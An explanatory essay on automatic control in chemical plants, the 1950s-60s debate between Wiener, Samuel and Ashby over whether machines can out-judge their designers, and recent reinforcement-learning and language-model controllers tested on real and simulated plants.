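# Whether a fast automated controller could become smarter than the humans who supervise it, and whether human experience keeps a role

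## Controllers, plants and the people who supervise them

An automatic controller is a machine that measures a physical process and adjusts it. Chemical plants, oil refineries and power grids run on these controllers, which react faster and more steadily than people can. Human operators still supervise them from the control room, correcting them and taking charge when something goes wrong. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, is the classic statement of the worry that a machine too fast for its makers to check might also outdo them in judgement. Whether that could happen in an industrial plant depends on what its controllers already do and which decisions engineers have left to people.

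### The feedback loop

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as the active use of a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their desired values. For example, engineers may want to keep a reactor at 120 °C, the setpoint, while the chemicals inside give off heat as they react. A thermometer measures the temperature, and the controller calculates how far it is from the setpoint. The controller then opens the cooling-water valve further if the reactor is too hot, or closes it partway if the reactor is too cold. Engineers call this a feedback loop because each adjustment affects the next measurement, which the controller uses to adjust the valve again.

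Suppose the valve normally stands 40 percent open, and the controller opens it by 2 percentage points for every degree of excess heat:

valve opening (%) = 40 + 2 × (temperature − 120)

At 123 °C the valve stands at 46 percent. If the feed becomes warmer, the reactor may need a 50 percent opening to hold steady. This proportional rule opens the valve that far only at 125 °C, so the temperature settles five degrees too high. Skogestad recounts that in the 1920s somebody had to correct this offset by hand. Engineers then added "automatic reset", a term that grows as long as an error persists and so drives the error to zero. For some processes they also added "pre-act", a term that responds to how quickly the temperature is changing. The three terms are now called proportional, integral and derivative, and a controller that combines them is a PID controller.

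Most controllers in the chemical industry are still of this kind. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains that most processes run at or near a steady state, where a simple linear approximation usually describes them well enough.

### The layers of a modern plant

Loops like the reactor's make up the regulatory layer, the lowest control layer in the plant. According to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023), this layer carries out commands from the layers above within seconds and absorbs quick disturbances. Loops can also be nested in a cascade, a common arrangement for reactor temperature. The temperature controller sends a setpoint to a faster controller that regulates the flow of cooling water, rather than moving the valve itself. If the pressure in the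 water main drops, the flow controller compensates before the reactor warms.

Separate loops can work against each other, since a change in the reactor also changes what flows into the equipment downstream. Many plants therefore place model predictive control above the regulatory layer. A computer holds a mathematical model of the process and uses it to predict how the temperatures, pressures and flows will develop over some period ahead. It searches for the series of adjustments that keeps them nearest their setpoints without breaking any limit, applies only the first adjustment, takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. The model is typically a linear one that engineers have fitted to experiments on the plant, and the method depends on its remaining accurate. (Control engineers call this the supervisory layer, although it is a machine and has nothing to do with the human supervisor.)

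Real-time optimization sits higher still and chooses the setpoints themselves. It minimizes an economic cost, which Skogestad writes as

cost = price of feed × feed − price of product × product + price of energy × energy

The calculation usually assumes that the plant has settled into a steady state, and it runs every few hours or days.

Each layer has to be slower than the one beneath it, by a factor of at least four and preferably ten according to Skogestad's rule of thumb. If a lower layer approaches a new setpoint exponentially with time constant τ, it covers a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance in time t, which is 63 percent after one time constant and 98 percent after four. By then the last command has taken effect and the upper layer can issue another. At a factor of three or less, the two layers begin to disturb each other. Regulatory loops act in seconds, so by this rule model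 predictive control should act over tens of seconds to minutes.

Few plants have every layer of the control hierarchy. Skogestad reports that industry usually has no optimization layer, and model predictive control is common mainly in refining and petrochemicals. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* show the operator at the same levels as the predictive and optimizing software, which is a fair picture of practice because people do the work that hasn't been automated.

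Alarms and the safety system have a different purpose from these layers, which exist to run the plant well. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes a plant's normal operating limits from its safe operating limits. When a measurement leaves the normal range, an alarm alerts the operator but does not change the process. Engineers have to set the alarm early enough for an operator who is present to assess the condition and act. According to HSE, the typical assumption for a well-designed system is that the operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, though exceptional care over training and alarm design may reduce this to one in a hundred. HSE presents these as planning figures, not as measurements of any particular control room.

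If the process goes past its safe limits, the safety system automatically shuts down, or "trips", the plant. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant on which researchers have tested control methods for decades, trips when its reactor reaches 175 °C or a pressure of 3,000 kilopascals. The system acts as soon as a measurement reaches its limit, without diagnosing the cause. HSE requires the safety system to be sufficiently independent of the ordinary controllers, for instance through separate sensors, wiring and logic, so that one fault does not disable both. The safety system depends only on its designers having foreseen the hazard and on its own equipment working.

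### Outside the design envelope

A controller's design envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers built and tested it. An abnormal situation is a condition outside that range that requires a diagnosis and a decision. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, observes that every layer of the control hierarchy depends on the process being inside the envelope. Worn equipment, faulty sensors, stuck valves and disturbances nobody planned for can all push the process outside it.

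Deposits may build up in the reactor's cooling jacket, so that the same flow of water removes less heat. The controller hides the problem by opening the valve a little further each week to keep the temperature at 120 °C, until the valve is fully open and the temperature still climbs. A thermometer stuck at 115 °C is worse, because the controller follows its rule and closes the cooling valve while the reactor heats up. A supervisor who notices the pressure rising while the temperature reads low can suspect the thermometer, but no single-loop controller compares the two readings.

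Such cases fall between the ordinary controllers and the safety system. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, point out that neither necessarily determines the best correction after a fault. A failed pump may call for starting the standby, and a deteriorating heat exchanger for running the plant at a lower rate. Operators typically have to work this out before the safety system shuts the plant down. The simulated plant in the paper has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 safety functions. In 20 scenarios with one or more faults and no intervention, the plant stopped in 18. The researchers chose the faults, so the figure doesn't indicate how often real plants stop, but it does show that the ordinary loops can do little about faults they were not built for.

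Stopping a train is usually enough to make it safe. Alhazmi notes that driverless metro lines run without staff on board because a train in trouble can come to a safe halt. Shutting down a chemical plant may not be enough, because it holds hot material under pressure and a reaction that gives off heat does not end when somebody closes the feed valve. HSE's guidance therefore covers both passive protective actions, such as isolating equipment or removing its power, and actions that must continue, such as supplying emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that inhibits the reaction. The continuing actions depend on water, electricity or compressed air during the emergency.

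Stopping the plant also loses production and takes it through shutdown and a later start-up, the phases in which, according to Alhazmi, process-safety incidents concentrate. Alhazmi's conclusion that halting cannot resolve an abnormal situation in a chemical plant is a little too strong, since the safety system is there to trip the plant to a safe state. But a trip is a last resort with its own risks, so good decisions short of a trip are valuable.

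### From turning valves to supervising

Skogestad writes that early continuous plants had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical as plants grew. The first general-purpose three-term controller went on sale in 1939. Operators in chemical and refining plants now typically supervise the process and issue commands instead of controlling it directly, according to *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026). However, the *Supervisory control* slides list manual control as still common.

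The engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to name the new role and develop its theory. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control, in the strict sense, as one or more people setting the initial conditions for a computer, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes the feedback loop. The term comes from the management of staff, where a manager gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the subordinates are, the less the manager needs to be involved. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

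Their report divides the supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. In a short essay, Sheridan, in *Automation*, adds diagnosis. With planning and instructing taken together as the setting of goals, the tasks are these:

- Setting goals: deciding what the plant should do, and giving the controller the setpoints and programs that express it.
- Monitoring: watching the automatic operation and making small changes to setpoints.
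- Diagnosing: finding out what has gone wrong, often from measurements that are incomplete or contradict one another.
- Intervening: breaking into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to act by hand in an emergency. When supervisors replace the controller's decision with their own, this is an override.
- Learning: drawing from experience what will make the next plan better.

Monitoring and small adjustments go round in quick cycles, while what the supervisor learns feeds back into planning only over long periods.

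The psychologist Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, described normal supervision as a search. The supervisor scans many readings to check that each is tolerably close to its setpoint, and with conventional instruments has little else to do. In an abnormal situation, however, the supervisor must take control of the process again, working valves and switches. Moray also observed that most of the processes people supervise are fairly slow, perhaps because designers either keep them slow or automate the fast ones. One exception he gave was the first seconds of a failure in a nuclear power plant. Three years later, in *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people to handle the remaining conditions.

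### Two separate questions

Controllers are faster than people. The PID controller of 1939 could already correct a valve more promptly than an operator, without any judgement. Supervisors still handled the unusual cases. Sheridan and Hennessy recorded the prevailing belief of 1984 that, for most complex processes, a human supervisor was far better than any computer-based control system at optimizing in nonroutine circumstances. One reason they gave was that nobody could quantify the control criteria or write the plant's equations in such circumstances. A controller that could diagnose and decide without having all of this specified beforehand would remove that obstacle. Trials that gave controller and supervisor the same faults and information could in principle show whether the controller had come to judge better.

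A human supervisor might still be useful if the controller became smarter. The plant's safety system has a fixed trip at 175 °C, which is far cruder than model predictive control. Engineers keep it because it is independent of the controllers it backs up, and so is less likely to fail for the same reason. Similarly, a supervisor with poorer judgement than the controller might make different mistakes from it, or know something about the plant that no instrument measures. But the supervisor could also make matters worse by overriding the controller when it was right. Whether the supervisor helps more often than they do harm depends on how much their mistakes overlap with the controller's, and on whether they can tell when the controller is wrong.

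## Whether a machine can exceed the judgement of its makers

Engineers write the rules that a plant's controller follows, from the three terms of a PID loop to the model in the predictive layer. Wiener argued in 1960 that writing a machine's rules need not limit it to its makers' judgement, as the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had in 1952. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program was Wiener's main evidence, published a refutation within months. To judge their dispute, it helps to separate the different meanings of "smarter".

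### Four senses of "smarter"

A machine could be smarter than a person in any of these senses:

- Quicker: it reaches an answer in less time.
- Better at one task: its decisions in one field, such as chess or temperature control, lead to better results.
- Better at forming criteria: it is better at working out which features of a situation matter and how much weight each deserves.
- Better across tasks: it does well on a wide variety of problems, including some that its makers did not prepare it for.

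The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes thinking well, thinking quickly and thinking broadly. Breadth is the variety of things a thinker can conceive and of thought processes it can use.

A household thermostat reacts faster than the people in the house, but its speed does not give it better criteria or make it competent at anything else. It turns the boiler on when the room falls half a degree below the setpoint, usually before anyone feels cold, and it works through the night. If somebody leaves a window open, the thermostat keeps burning fuel to heat the room because it cannot detect the window. It also cannot revise the setpoint when the house is empty.

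A chess program can be better than any person at its one task. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and programs on mobile phones now beat the strongest human players. But a program can play very strong chess using criteria its programmers chose, such as the value of each piece. It may also be unable to play checkers (draughts), let alone run a reactor.

Forming criteria is important in a plant. For example, a supervisor who suspects deposits in the reactor's cooling jacket might start watching the valve position instead of the temperature, which changes the criterion for a healthy process.

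### The argument from the programmer

The case against machines surpassing their makers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine does only what its instructions specify.
2. The instructions come entirely from the programmer.
3. Programmers cannot put better judgement into the instructions than they have themselves.
4. Therefore a machine cannot judge better than its programmer.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He also rejected the further conclusion people often drew, that a machine must always remain subject to its makers because they can step in and change its policy at any time.

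However, a machine can be more skilled than its designer and still be under the designer's control. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) describes a chess-playing computer that might well defeat the designer of its program, although the designer could easily weaken its play.

### A program that beat its programmer

Samuel wrote his checkers program for the IBM 704 computer. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he calculated that exploring every path through the game would take about 10²¹ centuries, even at three moves per billionth of a second. The program therefore looks only a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and further when captures are pending. It scores each position at the end of this search. It then works backward, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the machine,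 and plays the move with the best remaining result.

The score is a weighted sum of features of the position. In simplified form:

score = w₁ × piece advantage + w₂ × mobility + …

Changing the weights changes which positions the program rates as good. In an invented example, one move leads to a piece advantage of 1 and a mobility of −2, and another leads to a piece advantage of 0 and a mobility of 3. With a weight of 4 on piece advantage and 1 on mobility, the moves score 2 and 3, so the program chooses mobility over the extra piece. If learning halves the weight on mobility, the scores become 3 and 1.5, and the program chooses the extra piece instead.

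Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter. The list was incomplete and partly redundant, and he left the program to find the weights for most of the features, including whether each weight should be positive or negative. He also chose not to improve its game with standard openings. The program learned partly by playing both sides of the board. In one form of learning, it stored positions with their scores. If a stored score came from a three-move search, and the program reached that position at the end of another three-move search, it had in effect looked six moves ahead.

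Samuel's program could learn to play better than he did after 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. Wiener puts the figure at 10 to 20 hours. He took this as proof that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations. People who had played against such programs reported that the programs showed originality in their tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy. Wiener also said that the machines had escaped from the completely effective control of the man who made them. That doesn't follow, because although Samuel could no longer predict the program's play or beat it, he could still change any line of the program or switch it off.

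The program was also much weaker than its victory over its programmer suggests. Wiener noted that it was clumsy in the endgame because it applied the same strategy at every stage. It once won a game against one of America's best players, but Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that even an improved version could not outplay the masters. In a harsher draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that players below master level had found basic weaknesses in the improved version and could lead it into positions that it played very badly. He called the program's learning "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method.

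### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he agrees with the popular saying that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. He argues that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. He thinks anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

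Samuel's claim is more plausible as one about where a machine's procedures and purposes come from than as one about how well it plays. He cannot have meant that a program never plays better than its programmer, since he had reported the year before that his own did. Suppose the program comes to value mobility highly. Samuel did not choose that weight, but it resulted from his decisions: he put mobility on the list, wrote the rule for adjusting weights and defined what counted as winning.

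Samuel's checkers program could learn how to win, but it had no means of discovering that it ought to be playing a different game. Samuel fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. If he had reversed the sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would only have made it better at giving pieces away. Samuel described the sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

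Samuel's claim that we must either believe in magic or deny human will is less convincing. People also get many of their intentions from teachers, employers and needs they did not choose, yet a chess player's plan does not belong to the player's teacher. Many philosophers hold that human actions have causes and that the will is still real. So the origin of an intention does not settle whose intention it is. Wiener's thesis does not depend on whether machines have a will, because a machine without one could still make better decisions than its designer.

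### Ashby's selection amplifier

In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, Ashby (1952) asked whether a machine can show more "design" than its designer put into it. The argument from design for the existence of God assumes that it cannot. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, summarizes his answer that a machine can eventually do so if its designer lets it use information from its own experience. On this view, the machine's true designer is the human together with the environment.

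The same chapter reprints *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the 1956 paper in which Ashby worked out the mechanism. He treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones. Generating possibilities is easy, since a child doodling symbols will eventually write a correct equation, but the child will write incorrect ones just as readily. With some mathematical experience, the child produces fewer equations and selects better among them.

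Ashby then addressed the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He compared it to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could amplify a man's power, because a machine gives out no more work than somebody puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running. Energy is conserved both when he lifts the coal and when the burning coal drives the machinery, but his small effort releases a much larger supply of energy that was already in the coal.

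Selection can also take place in two stages. Ashby imagined wanting a plumber and knowing only two, Brown and Green. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits of selection, so choosing Green takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit. That one-bit choice then determines a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, when his secretary finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory.

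The example shows that the amount of selection can grow, but it is a poor example of better judgement. The secretary follows an index that somebody else compiled and has no opinion on whether Green is any good. The only judgement in the story is the choice between Brown and Green. A machine can exceed its designer's judgement only if the later stage of selection uses information about what works that the designer did not have.

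Ashby's homeostat came closer to doing this. It had four electrical boxes, each acting on the others, and four needles that were meant to rest at their centres. Whenever the needles failed to settle there, the device changed its internal connections, drawing on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, until it found a stable one. Ashby had specified the goal and the possible combinations, but he did not foresee which would succeed. In 1961 Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built a machine from 304 matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses in a similar way. It began with random moves, then dropped those that led to defeats and reinforced those that led to wins.

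At the 1952 Macy conference, one of a series of meetings on cybernetics, Ashby discussed a chess-playing machine that would work by variation and selection. He set aside brute analysis, in which the machine works out moves and replies. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener during the war, objected that strategy cannot be separated from analysis and that randomness adds no information.

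Bigelow was right about randomness. A table of random numbers has no connection with chess, so it cannot indicate which move is good. In a later paper, *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby wrote that both people and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. In his kind of machine, the random numbers supply things to try, and the information comes from the results of the trials, which correspond to the stoker's coal.

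Yes-or-no results provide information slowly, at most one bit each. Picking one entry out of 50,000 therefore takes at least 16 results, even if each one rules out half of the remaining entries. Trying the entries one at a time would take about 25,000 trials on average.

Samuel's experience also supports Bigelow on strategy and analysis. His program needed both look-ahead and learned weights, and each could partly make up for the other. He wrote in the draft epilogue that a program without a good way of evaluating positions has to search many paths to great depths.

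The objection Ashby took most seriously was that trial and error is slow. In one of his examples, a problem has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. Testing every combination at one per second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. A machine a trillion times faster would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years, which Ashby called practically no change. If the components could be set independently, however, there would be only 100,000 settings to test, and the slower machine would finish in a little over a day. For problems of this size, how far the problem can be split into independent parts matters far more than the machine's speed.

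Ashby listed other features that shorten the search. Knowledge of similar problems rules out some regions, and a model can stand in for the real system. Many natural systems are also continuous, so a small change in a setting has a small effect, and one trial gives information about nearby settings. He thought chess was a misleading test of a mechanical brain because moving a piece one square can transform a position. A chemical plant in normal operation is much smoother than chess, but its loops interact, so engineers cannot always tune them separately. A stuck valve or a runaway reaction is also the kind of abrupt change that makes search difficult.

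### Wiener's levels of policy

Wiener had a more specific account of how machines might keep improving. He divided a chess player's judgement into levels. The lowest is tactics, followed by strategy, then the general considerations that should determine the strategy, and finally how much of the past record is still relevant. Each level requires studying a longer past than the one below it. A player may also study the habits of a particular opponent. In Wiener's example, Nelson could attack boldly because he knew how inexperienced the continental navies were. He would have fought a long and indecisive campaign if he had assumed a perfect enemy.

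The simplest game-playing machine has fixed weights and stays at the lowest level. Samuel's program went a level higher by revising its weights based on earlier games. For a reactor, the levels might be, from lowest to highest, moving the cooling valve, choosing a temperature policy, and deciding whether last year's records still apply now that the plant has a new catalyst.

Wiener saw no specific limit to how far up this series machines could go, but he conceded that the brain was far better in the higher areas of logic because it can modify itself into a new machine. He expected that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain was better, although that level might keep rising. This cautious forecast is hard to disprove, since a defender can always point to a higher level. It also doesn't help an engineer decide which decisions a supervisor should keep today.

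Wiener reported that friends of his expected chess programs to reach master level within 10 to 25 years, or by about 1985, but he made no forecast of his own. Programs first beat strong players in the late 1980s, so his friends were only slightly optimistic. In 2006, a program on an ordinary desktop computer won a match against the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

### Which premises survive

The premise that a machine does only what its instructions specify is true of its procedure. Michie and Chambers specified every step their matchbox machine would take after a win or a defeat, but not the strategy it would end up with. Alan Turing had made a similar distinction in 1950. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he wanted machines to learn their part in his imitation game. He thought it would be a "gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so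 that they automatically built it up into an intended form, almost on a par with hiding a man inside it.

Any machine that learns from results gets some of its knowledge from those results, not all of it from its programmer. Samuel wrote the rule for adjusting the weights in his checkers program, but their values also depended on which positions had led to wins, which he did not know.

A program can show better judgement than its programmers even if it does not learn. Chinook, a checkers program from the University of Alberta, learned nothing from its own games. Its creators gave it openings from grandmasters' games, a way of scoring positions, a deep search and a database of endgames. In 1990 it finished second to Marion Tinsley in the US Nationals and so qualified to play for the human world championship. People can write down a procedure without being able to work out its results, and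 a computer can follow it much further than they can.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained the backgammon program Neurogammon on 400 games that he had played against himself, with his own move marked as the best in every position. It reached the level of an intermediate human player. His program TD-Gammon, completed in 1992, used the same human-designed features but learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). It played at the level of a world-class tournament player. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, but it fits Ashby's account. A program that copies its author's moves has little chance of going far beyond the author unless it has another source of information, such as the results of its games.

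Samuel's view of intentions holds up better. None of these programs chose to play its game or decided what counted as winning. Whether designers can still give a controller the wrong goal is a separate problem. Samuel also did not think that machines would stay at a low level. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field neither a myth nor a threat, and described its aim as handing over to machines some of the problems that still seemed to require human intelligence. Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears an "almost paranoid obsession", but he expected computers to enter many domains that Wiener had once thought closed to them. By then the two men's writings differed more about how dangerous machines were than about what machines could do.

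The game programs therefore show that a machine can be faster than its makers and better at one task. They only partly show that a machine can form its own criteria, because they computed their own weights but worked largely from features that people had devised. They don't show that a machine can do well across many kinds of task. Samuel's method required new programming for each application, and he thought general-purpose learning machines were a long way off. A single language model now answers questions on chemistry, law and programming, so machines are no longer limited to narrow tasks as these early programs were.

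### Designers and experienced supervisors

Samuel's program outplayed Samuel but not the masters. There may be a similar gap between the engineer who designs a controller and a supervisor who has run the plant for twenty years. The engineer may understand heat transfer better and still not know which valve tends to stick in cold weather. So a controller may make better decisions than its designer and still do worse than the supervisor.

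Plants are also harder to learn from than games. Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules are definite and known, which he said was not true of many problems of economic importance. A checkers program has complete information about the board, and every game has a clear result. A plant controller must rely on instruments that may be faulty, and the effects of a poor decision on the equipment may not appear for months. Samuel later wrote that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had underestimated how hard it would be to connect computers to the real world, a problem that slowed the development of the automatic factory.

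A checkers program can lose a thousand games without harm, but nobody would let a controller learn about runaway reactions by causing them. Wiener likewise thought a machine for fighting wars would have to learn from war games, because humanity might not survive enough real wars to train one and the techniques of war would change before the experience accumulated. A controller would have to learn about most serious faults in a simulator, which leaves out whatever its builders did not know about or think to include. An experienced supervisor may have seen some of what it omits. But most supervisors have met few serious emergencies, so a controller that has practised thousands of simulated ones could well judge better wherever the simulator is accurate.

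## How well AI controllers now run industrial plants

Reinforcement learning controllers already run parts of real plants in normal operation. In three 2026 studies, all using simulated plants, language models were given the supervisor's job in abnormal situations of working out what was wrong and what to do.

### Training on a simulator

A reinforcement-learning controller starts with no useful rule for moving the valves, so engineers train it on a simulator of the process. At each step the controller reads the simulated measurements and chooses an adjustment, the simulator calculates how the process responds, and a formula scores the result. Over many runs, the controller increasingly chooses the adjustments that led to higher total scores. The total includes later steps, so the controller can learn to use extra steam now if that prevents impure product an hour later.

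Engineers set the controller's priorities by writing its scoring formula. In an invented example, the controller of a distillation column (a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points) loses 10 points for every minute of impure product and 1 point for every tonne of steam used. An adjustment that saves 5 tonnes of steam but makes the product impure for two minutes gains 5 points and loses 20, so training discourages it. If the engineers had set the impurity penalty at 2 points a minute, the same adjustment would gain 5 points and lose 4, and the controller would learn to make it.

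*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why few process plants use the method: it needs a great many trials, it transfers poorly from one system to another, and it depends on a carefully designed score. A simulator supplies the trials cheaply and safely. Once the controller performs well there, engineers connect it to the plant's control system, usually one section at a time.

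Model predictive control uses a model to calculate every adjustment, whereas a reinforcement-learning controller can do most of its learning beforehand. Engineer Live's *AI agency* says one such algorithm finds control strategies without a predefined model. But the simulator used to train the controller is also a model of the plant, and the controller may learn the simulator's errors.

### A distillation column in Japan

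A reinforcement-learning controller from the automation supplier Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a plant of the Japanese chemical manufacturer JSR for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Automation World, *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*). It had to keep the product up to standard and the liquid in the column at a suitable level (Valve World, *Yokogawa & JSR use AI to control a chemical plant*). Operators had been using their judgement to set the valves by hand because, according to Yokogawa (2022), neither PID control nor more advanced methods had been able to do both.

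The plant now belongs to ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the controller in 2023 after a year of verification. According to company figures reported in Rubber Journal Asia's *Eneos applies Yokogawa's AI control at chemical plant*, the controller eliminated off-specification product and cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control. It remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's undated customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the controller as still in use.

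The 40 percent figure comes from comparing the controller with human operators on a real process, and it suggests that the controller was better at this one task. But the companies measured it themselves, and the result could reflect better judgement or just closer attention. A controller can adjust a column all night, while an operator has other equipment to watch and may choose a wasteful setting because it needs less correction.

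The announcements also make the achievement sound larger than it was. Yokogawa wrote of running a chemical plant, but the controller ran one column. Yokogawa (2023) says its claim of a world first at the 2023 adoption is based on a search of public sources by the market research firm IoT Analytics.

### The Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger deployment at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Several coordinated reinforcement-learning controllers run the plant's acid gas removal unit. The unit uses an amine solution to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, then heats the solution with steam so it can be reused.

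Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the controllers on it and checked their reliability. It then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the unit's core process. The controllers work through the plant's production control system and leave its existing safety functions in place. Engineer Live adds that the interlocks, which automatically block dangerous actions or force protective ones, remained intact. The plant should therefore have the same protection against a controller's bad decision as against an operator's.

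In its initial results, Yokogawa reports that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and power use by about 5 percent. The company also reports a steadier process and significantly less manual intervention, but gives no number for either. It was still evaluating the installation when it published these results, and it did not state the measuring period or the baseline. Engineer Live repeats the figures without an independent measurement. The composition of the incoming gas and the outdoor temperature affect such a unit, so a convincing test would alternate the new controllers with the old method under similar conditions.

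The published results cover efficiency and steadiness, not recovery from serious faults. Yokogawa defines its autonomous controllers as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Engineer Live omits this qualification and describes them as robust enough for critical energy applications.

Judging by these two deployments, learned controllers in such plants can now run a column or a processing unit, while the plant still has operators and independent safety systems. Alhazmi argues more broadly that automation now matches or exceeds human experts within the conditions it was designed for, and cites learned controllers that shape the plasma in experimental fusion reactors, steer balloons through the stratosphere and race drones against world champions. Each of these controllers has a single task with a measurable score.

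### A reasoning model in the supervisor's place

Alhazmi, who works at the technology centre of the Saudi chemicals company SABIC, tested whether general-purpose language models could manage abnormal situations in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant with 41 measurements and 12 inputs, including valves. The models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They received only operating instructions and a description of the plant, with no special training or worked examples.

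The ordinary loops kept running the plant, and the model sat above them. Each of its decisions went through these steps:

1. An alarm or a two-hourly check called the model, at most 12 times in a 48-hour run.
2. Software condensed the measurements into a summary of trends, fully open or closed valves, readings that contradicted each other, and the time left before each safety limit.
3. The model could try out an action on a simulator, which had no information about the actual disturbance.
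4. The model chose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action from a list of permitted actions.
5. A separate program checked the action and, if it failed, gave the reasons and allowed one revision.
6. An accepted action took effect three minutes later.

The time left before the plant trips is the margin to the limit divided by the rate of change. For example, if the limit on reactor pressure is 3,000 kilopascals and the pressure is 2,800 and rising by 50 an hour, the plant has (3,000 − 2,800) / 50 = 4 hours left.

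The model could not move a valve directly. It could change any of nine setpoints within fixed ranges, switch on either of two protective components, or start one of four prepared procedures, such as cutting production by a quarter. It could also do nothing, or order a controlled shutdown, which counted as a failure. The checking program rejected actions outside the permitted ranges. For setpoint changes and protective components, it also simulated the next six hours and rejected any action that would trip the plant when doing nothing would not, or would trip it more than six minutes sooner than doing nothing would.

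Alhazmi wrote 13 scenarios and ran each with three patterns of measurement noise, for 39 runs. Five scenarios needed no intervention, five ended in a trip under basic control, and three required a change of product grade that basic control could not achieve. The baselines were basic control alone and an engineered advanced controller with both protective components switched on from the start. One component corrects the mix of reactants, and the other cuts production as the plant approaches a limit.

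Under basic control, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. It never tripped under the main model, Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, or under the engineered controller. Alhazmi had adjusted the disturbances beforehand until basic control failed every time in five scenarios and the engineered controller never did, so the 15 trips don't indicate how often a real plant would trip. The 39 runs also don't prove that the model and the engineered controller are equally safe, because the 95 percent confidence interval allows a difference in trip rate of nine percentage points either way.

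The model was also more cautious than the engineered controller. In the dangerous scenarios, it kept the peak pressure slightly lower, at 2,774 kilopascals on average compared with 2,797, and fed in about 19 percent less of one reactant. Its instructions ranked safety above production, so this caution doesn't show poor judgement, but it would reduce output enough for a plant's owners to notice.

### Three trips and 42 needless interventions

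Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs with Sonnet-5 at low reasoning effort and with two other models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three of the resulting 156 runs ended in a trip.

Sonnet-5 at low effort caused one of the shutdowns by misdiagnosing a fault. The mix of reactants was wrong, but the model attributed the problem to a sticking valve, switched on the component that cuts production and kept adjusting setpoints. Liquid built up in the stripper, a vessel that purifies the product, until it reached the high-level limit and the plant shut down after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model identified the true cause in the same scenario, switched on the component that corrects the mix, and reduced production in stages to keep the levels under control. Longer reasoning may explain the difference, but Alhazmi did not repeat the two runs, and language models vary from one attempt to the next.

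GLM-5.2 caused the other two. In one run, the feed's composition was fluctuating in a way that basic control could handle alone. The model misdiagnosed this as several simultaneous faults and intervened until the stripper ran too low and tripped the plant. In the other, it correctly diagnosed a composition problem and switched on the right component. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed and corrected for this nonexistent fault until the stripper overfilled.

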